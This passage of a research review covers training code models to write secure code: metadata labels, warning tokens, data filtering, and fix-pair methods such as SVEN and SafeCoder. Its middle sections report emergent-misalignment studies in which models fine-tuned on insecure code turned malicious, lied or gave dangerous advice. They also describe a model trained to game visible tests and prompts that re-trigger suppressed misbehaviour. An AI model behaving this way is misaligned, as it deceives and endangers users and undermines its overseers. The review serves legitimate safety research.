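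A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The final phase, which omits the addresses, was essential. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses throughout training and then tested the model without them, it scored 28.8% on a set of difficult school science questions, compared with 42.7% for an ordinarily trained model.

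The web addresses still affected the model's output after the final phase of training. Prompts that began with en.wikipedia.org produced toxic output several times less often than ordinary prompts. The model scored 60.9% on common-sense questions when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% when it began with an anonymous message board's address.

This final phase trains the model on plain files, so if those files contain insecure code at the usual rate, the model's default will move back towards that rate. Curators could avoid this by using only their most trustworthy code at the end, which would combine labeling with removal. Gao and colleagues were mainly interested in efficiency and didn't test that.

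### Short prompts and fine-grained labels

Labels can also stop a model from learning to infer the same information from the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages so that they knew what each label meant. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. Only half of the training sentences had labels, so prompts without labels resembled text that every model had trained on.

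Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the start of a sentence, without labels, and checked whether it could finish it grammatically:

| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

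The models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely on five-token prompts. Higuchi and colleagues looked for the grammar in the models' internal activity and found that, on these prompts, the models had inferred it no better than chance. The model trained without labels had learned to infer the grammar from a few tokens. With longer prompts the difference largely disappeared, and some of the labeled models did slightly better than the unlabeled one.

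A request to "write a function that looks up a user's invoices" counts as a short prompt here because it gives no sign of whether the surrounding project is careful. A coding agent that has read twenty files has much more context, but it may infer from them that the project is careless and write careless code. The row with one label is the closest to a simple secure-or-vulnerable tag, and it shows no clear damage at five tokens. Detailed tags, such as one for each CWE type, could be riskier.

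Detailed labels can make training more efficient, however. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) put quality scores in front of web pages while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With finely graded scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. The same scores rounded to three levels gave no speed-up. A secure-or-vulnerable tag is even coarser, so its value would have to come from control over the model's output.

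The position of the label also mattered. When Fan and colleagues put the three-level score after the page, so that the model had to predict it from the text, the model matched the 100-billion-token result with 80 billion tokens. For code, a label at the end of every file would give the model practice at detecting flaws.

### Warning tokens inside unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm and inserted a warning token at a random 5% of positions in the unsafe ones. Safe pages never contained the token. Because the model learned to predict it like any other, the token's probability at each point gives a running estimate of danger.

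Their search method, SafeBeam, uses this estimate while the model writes. The model extends several partial answers in parallel. At each step, it discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token and keeps the most fluent of the rest. In the invoice function, opening a formatted string inside `db.execute` would ideally make a warning more likely, so the search would continue with the version that uses placeholders. The user doesn't have to supply a label, but each step takes more computation.

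Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. They then taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and trained them further on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken such refusals. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
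| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tokens and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Removal on its own made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The last step lowered the rate from 20.0% to 8.4%, but it added the tokens and the search together, so the table doesn't show how the tokens would affect the rate in ordinary use, without the search.

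When the warning tokens were added only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tokens were in the pretraining data. The 8% figure matches the full method's result, so the model with tokens in its pretraining data probably had the rewritten text and refusals as well. If so, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of early tagging.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the rewritten text, refusals and warning tokens entered the training data. Their models read only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining. Immediately after pretraining, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling, and those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. SafeBeam, however, worked best when the tokens were present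 from the beginning. Models with a later start also saw less rewritten text, although the results did not simply follow the amount.

These findings apply only partly to code. A model has to recognize a harmful request from the prompt, but most programming requests are harmless and the danger is that the model will write flawed code in response. Training without flawed code may therefore do less harm when a model writes a new function than when it reviews an old one or works among insecure files.

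### Where removal has worked

Removing data has worked well for keeping specialised knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deleted the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained terms related to dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models had far less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss of unrelated ability. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it.

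O'Brien and colleagues tried to reconcile this with the poor results of removal in *Safety Pretraining*. They hypothesized that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so deleting those documents removes it. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that don't depend on precise knowledge, so they can survive the deletion.

Most insecure code looks more like a tendency. An injectable query needs only string formatting and a database call, both common in sound code, so a model could combine them without ever having read an injectable query. Removal should work best, however, on flaws that depend on a particular name, since a model that had never seen MD5 mentioned could hardly choose it to hash a password. Removal can also make a tendency less frequent, as it did in the Semgrep experiment.

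The filtered biology models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. A code model trained on filtered data would presumably also pick up an insecure pattern from neighbouring files.

The amount of good material that removal wastes depends on how much the curator deletes at a time. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models while trying to keep biology. They compared deleting whole documents with excluding single tokens. One of their methods changes the usual loss to

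L = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a token that the classifier flags and 1 for any other. The model still reads the flagged token as context, but it gets no practice in writing it. In another version, a neutral placeholder also hides the token from the model.

Excluding tokens removed more medical knowledge than deleting documents did when both methods reduced biology performance equally. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, hiding the tokens increased the computation needed to reach the same loss on medical text by a factor of more than 7,000. Deleting documents increased it by a factor of about 30.

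With this method, a curator could exclude the one line vulnerable to injection in a 400-line file and train on the other 399, which addresses much of the objection about waste. The method doesn't help when the flaw is an omission, such as the missing path check in the file server.

### Flaws that nobody labeled

Removal and labeling both depend on recall, the share of flaws that the labels find. Suppose 30% of the uses of some pattern are insecure, and the labels catch a share r of those without any false alarms. The insecure share of the unlabeled uses is then

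u = 0.3(1 − r) / (1 − 0.3r)

If the labels catch 20% of the insecure uses, u = 0.24/0.94, or 25.5%. If they catch 90%, u = 0.03/0.73, or 4.1%.

Removal leaves only the unlabeled uses, so a perfectly trained model writes the insecure form 25.5% of the time in the first case. With labeling, the model trains on everything, but when asked for sound code it reproduces those same unlabeled uses, so the rate is again 25.5%. If the model chooses its own label, it writes the insecure form in 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.255 = 0.30 of cases, the same rate as if it had been trained without labels.

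Recall has to be fairly high before either method makes much difference. The labels must cover 59% of the insecure uses to halve the original rate to 15%. A recall of one third, the highest consistent with Croft's estimate of hidden vulnerabilities, would leave the unlabeled pool 22.2% insecure.

False alarms do less damage here than missed insecure uses. Suppose 30% of uses are insecure, and a crude rule catches 90% of them but also flags 30% of the secure ones. The unflagged pool is then 5.8% insecure (0.03/0.52). Flagging 48% of all uses is wasteful, but it leaves a much cleaner pool than perfectly precise labels that catch only 20% of the insecure uses.

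Experiments with medical text support the same conclusion. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to flag far more text, but this somewhat reduced the model's general performance. O'Brien and colleagues also prioritized recall. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that their biology classifier caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

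A static analyser that reports everything suspicious may be more useful than CVE labels for removing flawed code, even if many of its reports are wrong. It wouldn't suit fix pairs, which need precise labels.

The calculation assumes that a model learns nothing about unlabeled flaws from the labeled ones. Shilov and colleagues developed a method that uses what a model does learn about unlabeled material from labeled examples. They reserve a small part of the network for unwanted material. They train only that part on text labeled as unwanted, and switch it off when training on text known to be acceptable. They train the whole network normally on uncertain text. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

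They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material. Ordinary filtering became less effective when even a few Spanish stories went unlabeled. The new method held up better because the unlabeled Spanish stories still mostly changed the reserved part. The model's English was somewhat worse than after filtering, and in a second test, on Wikipedia, general learning took 6% more computation. Secure and insecure code share nearly all their vocabulary, so they would probably be much harder to separate than two languages.

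Another way around the limit is to label code that someone has checked. Suppose reviewers approve some uses of the pattern and 5% of those are insecure. A model that has learned the "reviewed" label well would write the insecure form about 5% of the time when given that label, however many flaws remain elsewhere in the corpus. Removal could match this only by deleting everything that nobody had reviewed. The repaired versions in fix commits are an obvious source of such labels, although some of them later need another security patch. The model would also need enough reviewed code to learn what the label means.

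### Tags on code

A limited search, which did not cover deprecation tags, found no code model pretrained on files with CVE or other security tags. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* divides safety work during pretraining into filtering the corpus and changing the training objective. The methods for secure code reviewed in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026), such as SVEN's learned prefixes, adjust an existing model or guide its output.

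The nearest case is *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025), which describes a language model for analysing security text. The model's pretraining data included vulnerability advisories and about 2 million tokens of vulnerable code, alongside more than 13 billion tokens of text. The model was therefore trained on the advisories as prose, and the paper's description of the data doesn't mention any tags on the code.

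*CodeBC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested tags in fine-tuning on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and are usually written in Solidity. The training data was 7,567 contracts checked by the static analyser Slither, which reported no vulnerability in 1,782 of them. CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained in three stages. It first filled in missing parts of the contracts with no reported vulnerability. Then it read contracts of both kinds and predicted the tag "security" or "vulnerable". Finally, it received a description with the tag and wrote the contract. Users of the finished model always supply the "security" tag.

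On 41 new tasks, with five attempts at each, the reported vulnerability rate was 61.95% for the original CodeLlama and 26.34% for CodeBC. The rate was 57.07% with only the first training stage, which used only secure contracts, and 44.87% with only the last stage, which used the tags. The lower rate with tags may not mean that labeling works better than removal, because the two stages trained the model on different tasks, and only the last taught it to write contracts from descriptions. In addition, the same tool, Slither, supplied the tags and graded the results.

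The reported vulnerability rate is misleading. Slither can analyse only contracts that compile, and just 43.90% of CodeLlama's did, so CodeLlama's reported rate of 61.95% must include many contracts that failed to compile. Wang and colleagues also report the share of contracts that compiled and had no detected vulnerability, which was 40.48% for CodeLlama and 78.56% for CodeBC. Those figures imply that Slither found a vulnerability in 7 of the 90 CodeLlama contracts that compiled (8%) and 17 of the 178 CodeBC contracts that compiled (10%). The published numbers are not fully consistent, since one partly trained version has a higher share of contracts that compiled with no detected vulnerability than of contracts that compiled at all. Still, they suggest that CodeBC learned to write Solidity that compiles, with no clear gain in security.

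## Does a warning label change what else a model learns from insecure code?

In several fine-tuning experiments, a sentence explaining why the code was insecure largely stopped models from learning harmful behavior outside programming. The models often still wrote insecure code, and some of the harmful behavior returned when a prompt resembled the explanation.

### Harmful answers from a coding dataset

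In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a chat model to write insecure code could make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Their training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a vulnerable answer. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that the users never asked for insecure code and the answers never warned of it. A typical example would be a request for the invoice function, answered with the injectable version without comment.

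After fine-tuning on this set, models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The usual test has eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it is benign) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on these eight questions, which they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

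*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes it as much less evident in smaller models.

Emergent misalignment can also come from training on data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI with new insecure answers to the same 6,000 requests, then with wrong advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects. The wrong advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, while correct answers in the same fields caused none.

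### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the same requests received secure answers, and the model did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the other, the answers were still insecure, but users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure programming. Models trained on this "educational" set did not become broadly misaligned either. The code was the same as in the main experiment, so the difference in results must have come from the stated context.

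This is the best evidence that a label can change what a model learns from a flawed example, but the label did not stop the model from learning the flaw. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the educational set wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original set. The explanation removed the side effect but not the insecure code, which is the main problem for a company that wants secure code.

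It did not remove the side effect completely, either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set seven times, and the resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the same questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned, even though the note said the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%.

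Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and versions trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Insecure code has only a weak effect on this model, so the test isn't sensitive, but the result suggests that the explanation may not protect every model.

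### What kind of author would write this?

Betley and colleagues suggested that the model responds to apparent intent. An assistant that gives vulnerable code to an unsuspecting user seems to mean harm, but one that supplies it on request does not. Nadaf describes a more general version, in which bad data is evidence about the kind of author the model is imitating. The model uses its estimate of the author on every subject, so a change in that estimate affects them all.

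A small calculation shows why the request could matter so much. Suppose the odds that an author is malicious start at 1 to 99. A malicious author puts a vulnerability in 90% of answers, and a well-meaning one in 10%. Each vulnerable answer then multiplies the odds by

p(vulnerable | malicious) / p(vulnerable | well-meaning) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Three such answers raise the odds to 729/99, or about 7 to 1. If the user asked for vulnerable code, both authors would provide it, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the explanation depends on it doing something similar.

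Studies of models' internal activity partly support this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many individual features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. After they rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code, its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

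In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If the persona comes from those stories, the insecure code only activates something the model learned elsewhere, and cleaning the code corpus would not remove it.

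Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf isolated a pattern in the Qwen model that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking this pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the first pattern also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so it may have blocked learning more generally.

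Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training data. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that they had only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. If fine-tuning had created a generally evil persona, distance should have mattered less.

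They also found that insecure code and bad advice change a model in different ways. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the internal direction associated with that training reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction taken from a version of the same model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

These results count against the idea that the model learns a single evil persona that takes over everywhere. They are less of a problem for the idea that stated intent matters, which rests mainly on the educational control. Similarity to the training data may also explain why misalignment returned when a question mentioned a class. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts, and this fits both sets of findings fairly well.

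### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting turns the educational control into a general method. The trainer adds an instruction that requests or describes the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both traits. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals.

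Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. Under the next-token loss, training pushes up the score of the token that actually comes next in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, adding the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.10.

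When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment. A milder instruction, which described an assistant whose code often has subtle errors but who is otherwise helpful and honest, worked too. A similar text that didn't mention errors didn't work, and neither did a meaningless marker. A warning label therefore has to mean something to the model to have this effect. A bare number such as CVE-1900-0001 would probably do little unless earlier training had connected it with vulnerable code.

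Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against a fault in the code itself. They trained Qwen 2 (7 billion parameters) only on programs that simply returned the value the visible test expected. The added instruction asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. When tested without the instruction, the model wrote fewer such programs and solved more problems than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training.

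This is more encouraging for code quality than the results on insecure code. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still wrote highly insecure code on tasks like those in training, but less insecure code on other programming tasks. They suggest that the instruction targeted malice rather than insecurity. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained with educational requests, which did ask for insecure code, also kept writing it. The studies used different models and tests, so it is hard to predict what a tag such as `# known flaw: CWE-89` would do.

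Wichers and colleagues also added their instructions to clean data, as would happen if vulnerability records labeled safe code as insecure, and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks. The instructions that produced the most unwanted behavior before training usually worked best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, which used the Qwen 2 model, no instruction produced any cheating before training, so the best instruction could not be chosen this way.

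The method can also be fragile. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it much less effective. Preliminary tests suggested that longer training weakens the protection too. A trainer also has to know about a fault to name it, so the method can't cover flaws that nobody has discovered.

### When the label becomes a trigger

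Tan and colleagues could easily bring back the misalignment in their inoculated models by telling the models they were evil. More surprisingly, the instruction "You write secure code" also brought some of it back. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models by giving them harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions did not produce misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

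Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that described this behavior. When they restored the instruction and asked the usual eight questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if a different model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, related but harmless instructions no longer caused any misalignment. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models, where a model presumably learns from its own attempts.

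*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when they produce internal activity in the model more like that produced by the instruction used in training. Code models would often receive such prompts, because security teachers ask for vulnerable examples, reviewers write "known flaw" above a function, and programmers paste advisories into requests for help. Developers who train with warning labels should therefore test the model with the labels' wording in the prompt, and check its general behavior as well as its code.

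### From a fine-tuning set to a whole corpus

All 6,000 answers in the original dataset were vulnerable, and they came from an assistant that seemed to be deceiving its users. Flaws in public code are mostly accidental and scattered among ordinary files. If models respond to apparent intent, accidental flaws should have much less effect on what else they learn.

In the earlier four-query corpus, three queries were injectable and one used placeholders. Suppose well-meaning programmers write the injectable form 75% of the time and malicious ones 90% of the time. Because both groups usually write the injectable form, an injectable query is only weak evidence of malice, multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. A query with placeholders multiplies them by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The whole corpus multiplies them by 1.2³ × 0.4, or about 0.69, which makes malice slightly less likely.

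GPT-4.1's behavior is consistent with this. The original model was presumably trained on a lot of flawed public code, yet it gave almost no misaligned answers. But OpenAI also trained it to be helpful and harmless, which could have hidden an effect from pretraining.

Experiments with mixed data are less reassuring. When Wang and colleagues combined secure and insecure code, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned only when 75% of the examples were insecure, although the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even with 90% insecure code. But when they asked for answers in a Python template like those in the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained at 5% insecure code.

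The conversations had mostly confined the problem to prompts that looked like programming, which doesn't help a code model much because most of its prompts look like that. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing clean data into poisoned data does not always dilute the poisoned data's effect and can strengthen it.

These are still fine-tuning experiments with deliberately harmful data. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text that people had written naturally, and saw broad misalignment only when the models had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining data, using small artificial tasks. Changing the share of "misaligned" pretraining examples between 32.5% and 100% made little difference to how widely later misalignment spread from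 an easy task, but mattered more for a hard one. Those shares are far higher than the share of known vulnerabilities in a code corpus.

Of these experiments, the one in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, by O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), is the closest to labeling in pretraining. They invented a token for a "quarantine" context and taught a model its meaning in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. To do this, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine and behave well elsewhere. Then they fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the instructions.

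Without the token, a midtrained 120-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers in 17% of tests on other subjects, compared with 41% for a model that saw the same instructions but had no midtraining. For risky advice itself, the rates were 21% and 49%. The results did not hold reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed risky advice better. Prompts similar to the training instructions again brought back some of the misalignment.

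That experiment taught the label early, but the harmful data was still deliberate and came later. *Safety Pretraining* put warning tokens in the pretraining data, but they marked harmful web text, not programming mistakes. Whether to label accidental flaws in a corpus therefore depends mainly on whether labels improve the code the model writes. The risk of broader harm is greater when someone collects thousands of vulnerable functions for fine-tuning, for instance to train a model on vulnerable and fixed versions. Such a set is much more like the one Betley and colleagues used, so its prompts should state plainly that the code is vulnerable and why it is included.

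## Can a model learn secure coding from vulnerable code and its fix?

After training on vulnerable code and its repaired version, small models (up to 7 billion parameters) wrote code with far fewer flaws that static analysers could detect. The gains shrink when tests also check that the code works, and they disappear for one well-known method.

### What a pair adds to a label

A model can learn from a "vulnerable" label only that something in a function is wrong. Pairing the function with its fix also shows where the fault is and what to write instead. The two versions of the invoice function differ only in the query, so the function's name, its database connection and its return statement can't be what made the old version vulnerable.

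A program can find this difference and set mₜ, the value that switched off the loss on medical tokens in the filtering experiment, to 1 for tokens that changed and 0 for the rest. These values, called a mask, limit training to the few changed tokens.

The mask includes any unrelated edits in the fix commit, such as a renamed variable. If the fix only adds code, as with the file server's path check, the old version's mask is all zeros, so the model learns nothing from that version.

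### SVEN's two prefixes

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, one of the first methods of this kind. The models it used are long out of date, but later methods have kept the masks.

SVEN keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. A prefix is a short sequence of vectors in the same form as the model's internal representation of text it has already processed. A prefix placed before the prompt acts like a written instruction, but training can adjust its values freely because they don't have to correspond to existing words. Each prefix is about 0.1% of the model's size.

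Training starts by comparing the two versions of each function. In the fixed version SVEN marks only the characters that changed, but in the vulnerable version it marks the whole line, so that there is usually something to learn from even if the fix only added characters to that line. SVEN then minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the ordinary next-token loss, restricted to the marked tokens:

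L_LM = − Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | c)

Here c is the prefix that matches the program, so the secure prefix learns from fixed versions and the vulnerable prefix from old ones. (The probabilities also depend on all the earlier tokens, which these formulas leave out.) The second loss contrasts c with the opposite prefix, c′:

L_CT = − Σ mₜ log [ P(xₜ | c) / (P(xₜ | c) + P(xₜ | c′)) ]

The third applies to the unmarked tokens. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to keep the model's predictions close to what they were without a prefix:

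L_KL = Σ (1 − mₜ) KL( P(· | c) ‖ P(·) )

The total loss is L_LM + w_CT L_CT + w_KL L_KL. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, He and Vechev set w_CT to 4 and w_KL to 1.6.

The invoice query shows what each loss does. Treat the choice between the formatted string and the placeholders as a single token, and suppose the placeholders have a probability of 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the vulnerable one. For the fixed version,

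L_LM = −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51
L_CT = −log(0.6 / 0.8) ≈ 0.29

If training lowers the vulnerable prefix's probability to 0.05, L_CT falls to −log(0.6/0.65) ≈ 0.08 while L_LM stays the same. L_CT trains the two prefixes to behave differently, but it isn't enough alone because it depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same L_CT as 0.6 and 0.2, which is 0.29, even though a model with that secure prefix would hardly ever write placeholders. L_LM prevents this because it would rise to 3.5.

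The KL term applies to the rest of the function. Suppose the original model gives the next token of the return statement a probability of 0.9, the secure prefix lowers it to 0.7, and a single alternative token has the remaining probability in both cases. The term is then 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.15. It is zero if the prefix doesn't change the probabilities.

He and Vechev tested SVEN on short programming tasks, each designed to elicit one type of weakness, and checked the generated code with CodeQL. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model wrote secure code 59.1% of the time without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the vulnerable one. In a task much like the file server, CodeGen often joined the requested path to the folder with `os.path.join`, but with the secure prefix it almost always called `safe_join`, a library function that rejects paths outside the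 folder.

The secure prefix reduced the share of HumanEval problems that the model solved on its first attempt from 14.0% to 11.7%. Adding the comment "The following code is secure" to the prompt instead of the prefix had no useful effect, and fine-tuning the whole model with such comments ruined its ability to write working code.

SVEN was less effective on types of weakness missing from its training data. On four such types, the share of generated code that was secure rose from 53.4% to 77.1%, but on another thirteen it rose only from 49.1% to 57.3%.

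### SafeCoder raises some tokens and lowers others

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to carry out requests from worked examples. Its method, SafeCoder, changes the model itself, so users need no prefix. Each security example contains a request, a vulnerable answer and a fixed one. For a request to write a function that generates an RSA encryption key, the vulnerable answer uses 1,024 bits and the fixed one uses 2,048. Changed tokens make up about 9% of the code on average.

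SafeCoder applies one loss to the changed tokens of the fixed answer, sₜ, and another to those of the vulnerable answer, vₜ:

L_sec = − Σ mₜ log P(sₜ)
L_vul = − Σ mₜ log(1 − P(vₜ))

The second is called an unlikelihood loss, and it falls as the vulnerable token becomes less probable. It does not favour any particular replacement. Suppose a model writes a query using a formatted string with probability 0.6, placeholders with probability 0.2, and strings joined with a plus sign, which are just as injectable, with probability 0.2. If applying L_vul to the formatted string lowers its probability to 0.2, the alternatives rise to 0.4 each, and the model still writes an injectable query 60% of the time. L_sec is needed to favour the placeholders.

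SafeCoder mixes the security examples with a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers so the model keeps its general abilities. StarCoder-1B wrote secure code in 62.9% of cases after ordinary instruction tuning and in 92.1% with SafeCoder. Five other models reached between 89% and 93% with SafeCoder. Scores on HumanEval changed little.

He and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see how much each contributed to the percentage of secure code:

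| Version of SafeCoder | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without the loss on vulnerable tokens | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Without masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| With only SVEN's training pairs | 74.1% | 69.2% |

Removing the masks lowered the score by 11 to 12 percentage points. Without masks, L_sec raises the probability of the code that both answers share, which is most of the function, while L_vul lowers it. Using fewer pairs lowered the score by even more, mainly because SVEN's pairs cover only nine types of weakness.

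SafeCoder brought no consistent gain on vulnerability types that were missing from the training data. Mistral-7B improved from 57.7% to 67.4%, but two models barely changed and StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4% to 57.4%. The main results also share a weakness with the Semgrep filtering experiment, because the same tool, here CodeQL, was used both to confirm the collected fixes and to grade the output.

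### Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation compares two answers to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) found that standard versions, such as DPO and SimPO, added almost nothing when applied to secure and insecure code, even though such code seems well suited to the method.

The experiment used 9,987 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python programs written by GPT-4o, each pair with an explanation of the flaw and its repair. Before training, 56.3% of the programs that StarCoder2-7B wrote for a security benchmark had at least one flaw, according to CodeQL and Bandit. Fine-tuning on the explanations and secure programs alone reduced this to 31.6%. DPO gave 31.8% and SimPO 32.0%. Localised preference optimisation (LPO), a new method that used masks, gave 11.4%.

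LPO first compares the changed tokens of the fixed program, F, with those of the vulnerable program, V:

Δ = (β / |F|) Σ mₜ log p(Fₜ) − (β / |V|) Σ mₜ log p(Vₜ)

|F| and |V| are the lengths of the two programs in tokens, and β is a constant. The loss is

L = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σ (1 − mₜ) log p(Fₜ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first part pushes Δ above a margin γ, and the second is the ordinary next-token loss on the rest of the fixed program.

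The masks probably help by excluding unchanged code that comes after the first difference between the two programs. Before that difference the text is identical, so the probabilities cancel in an ordinary comparison. Later tokens don't cancel exactly because the text before them differs. Without masks, training can therefore increase the gap by changing the probability of code unrelated to the flaw. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* attributes the failure to dilution, meaning that the many unchanged tokens weaken the signal from the few that matter.

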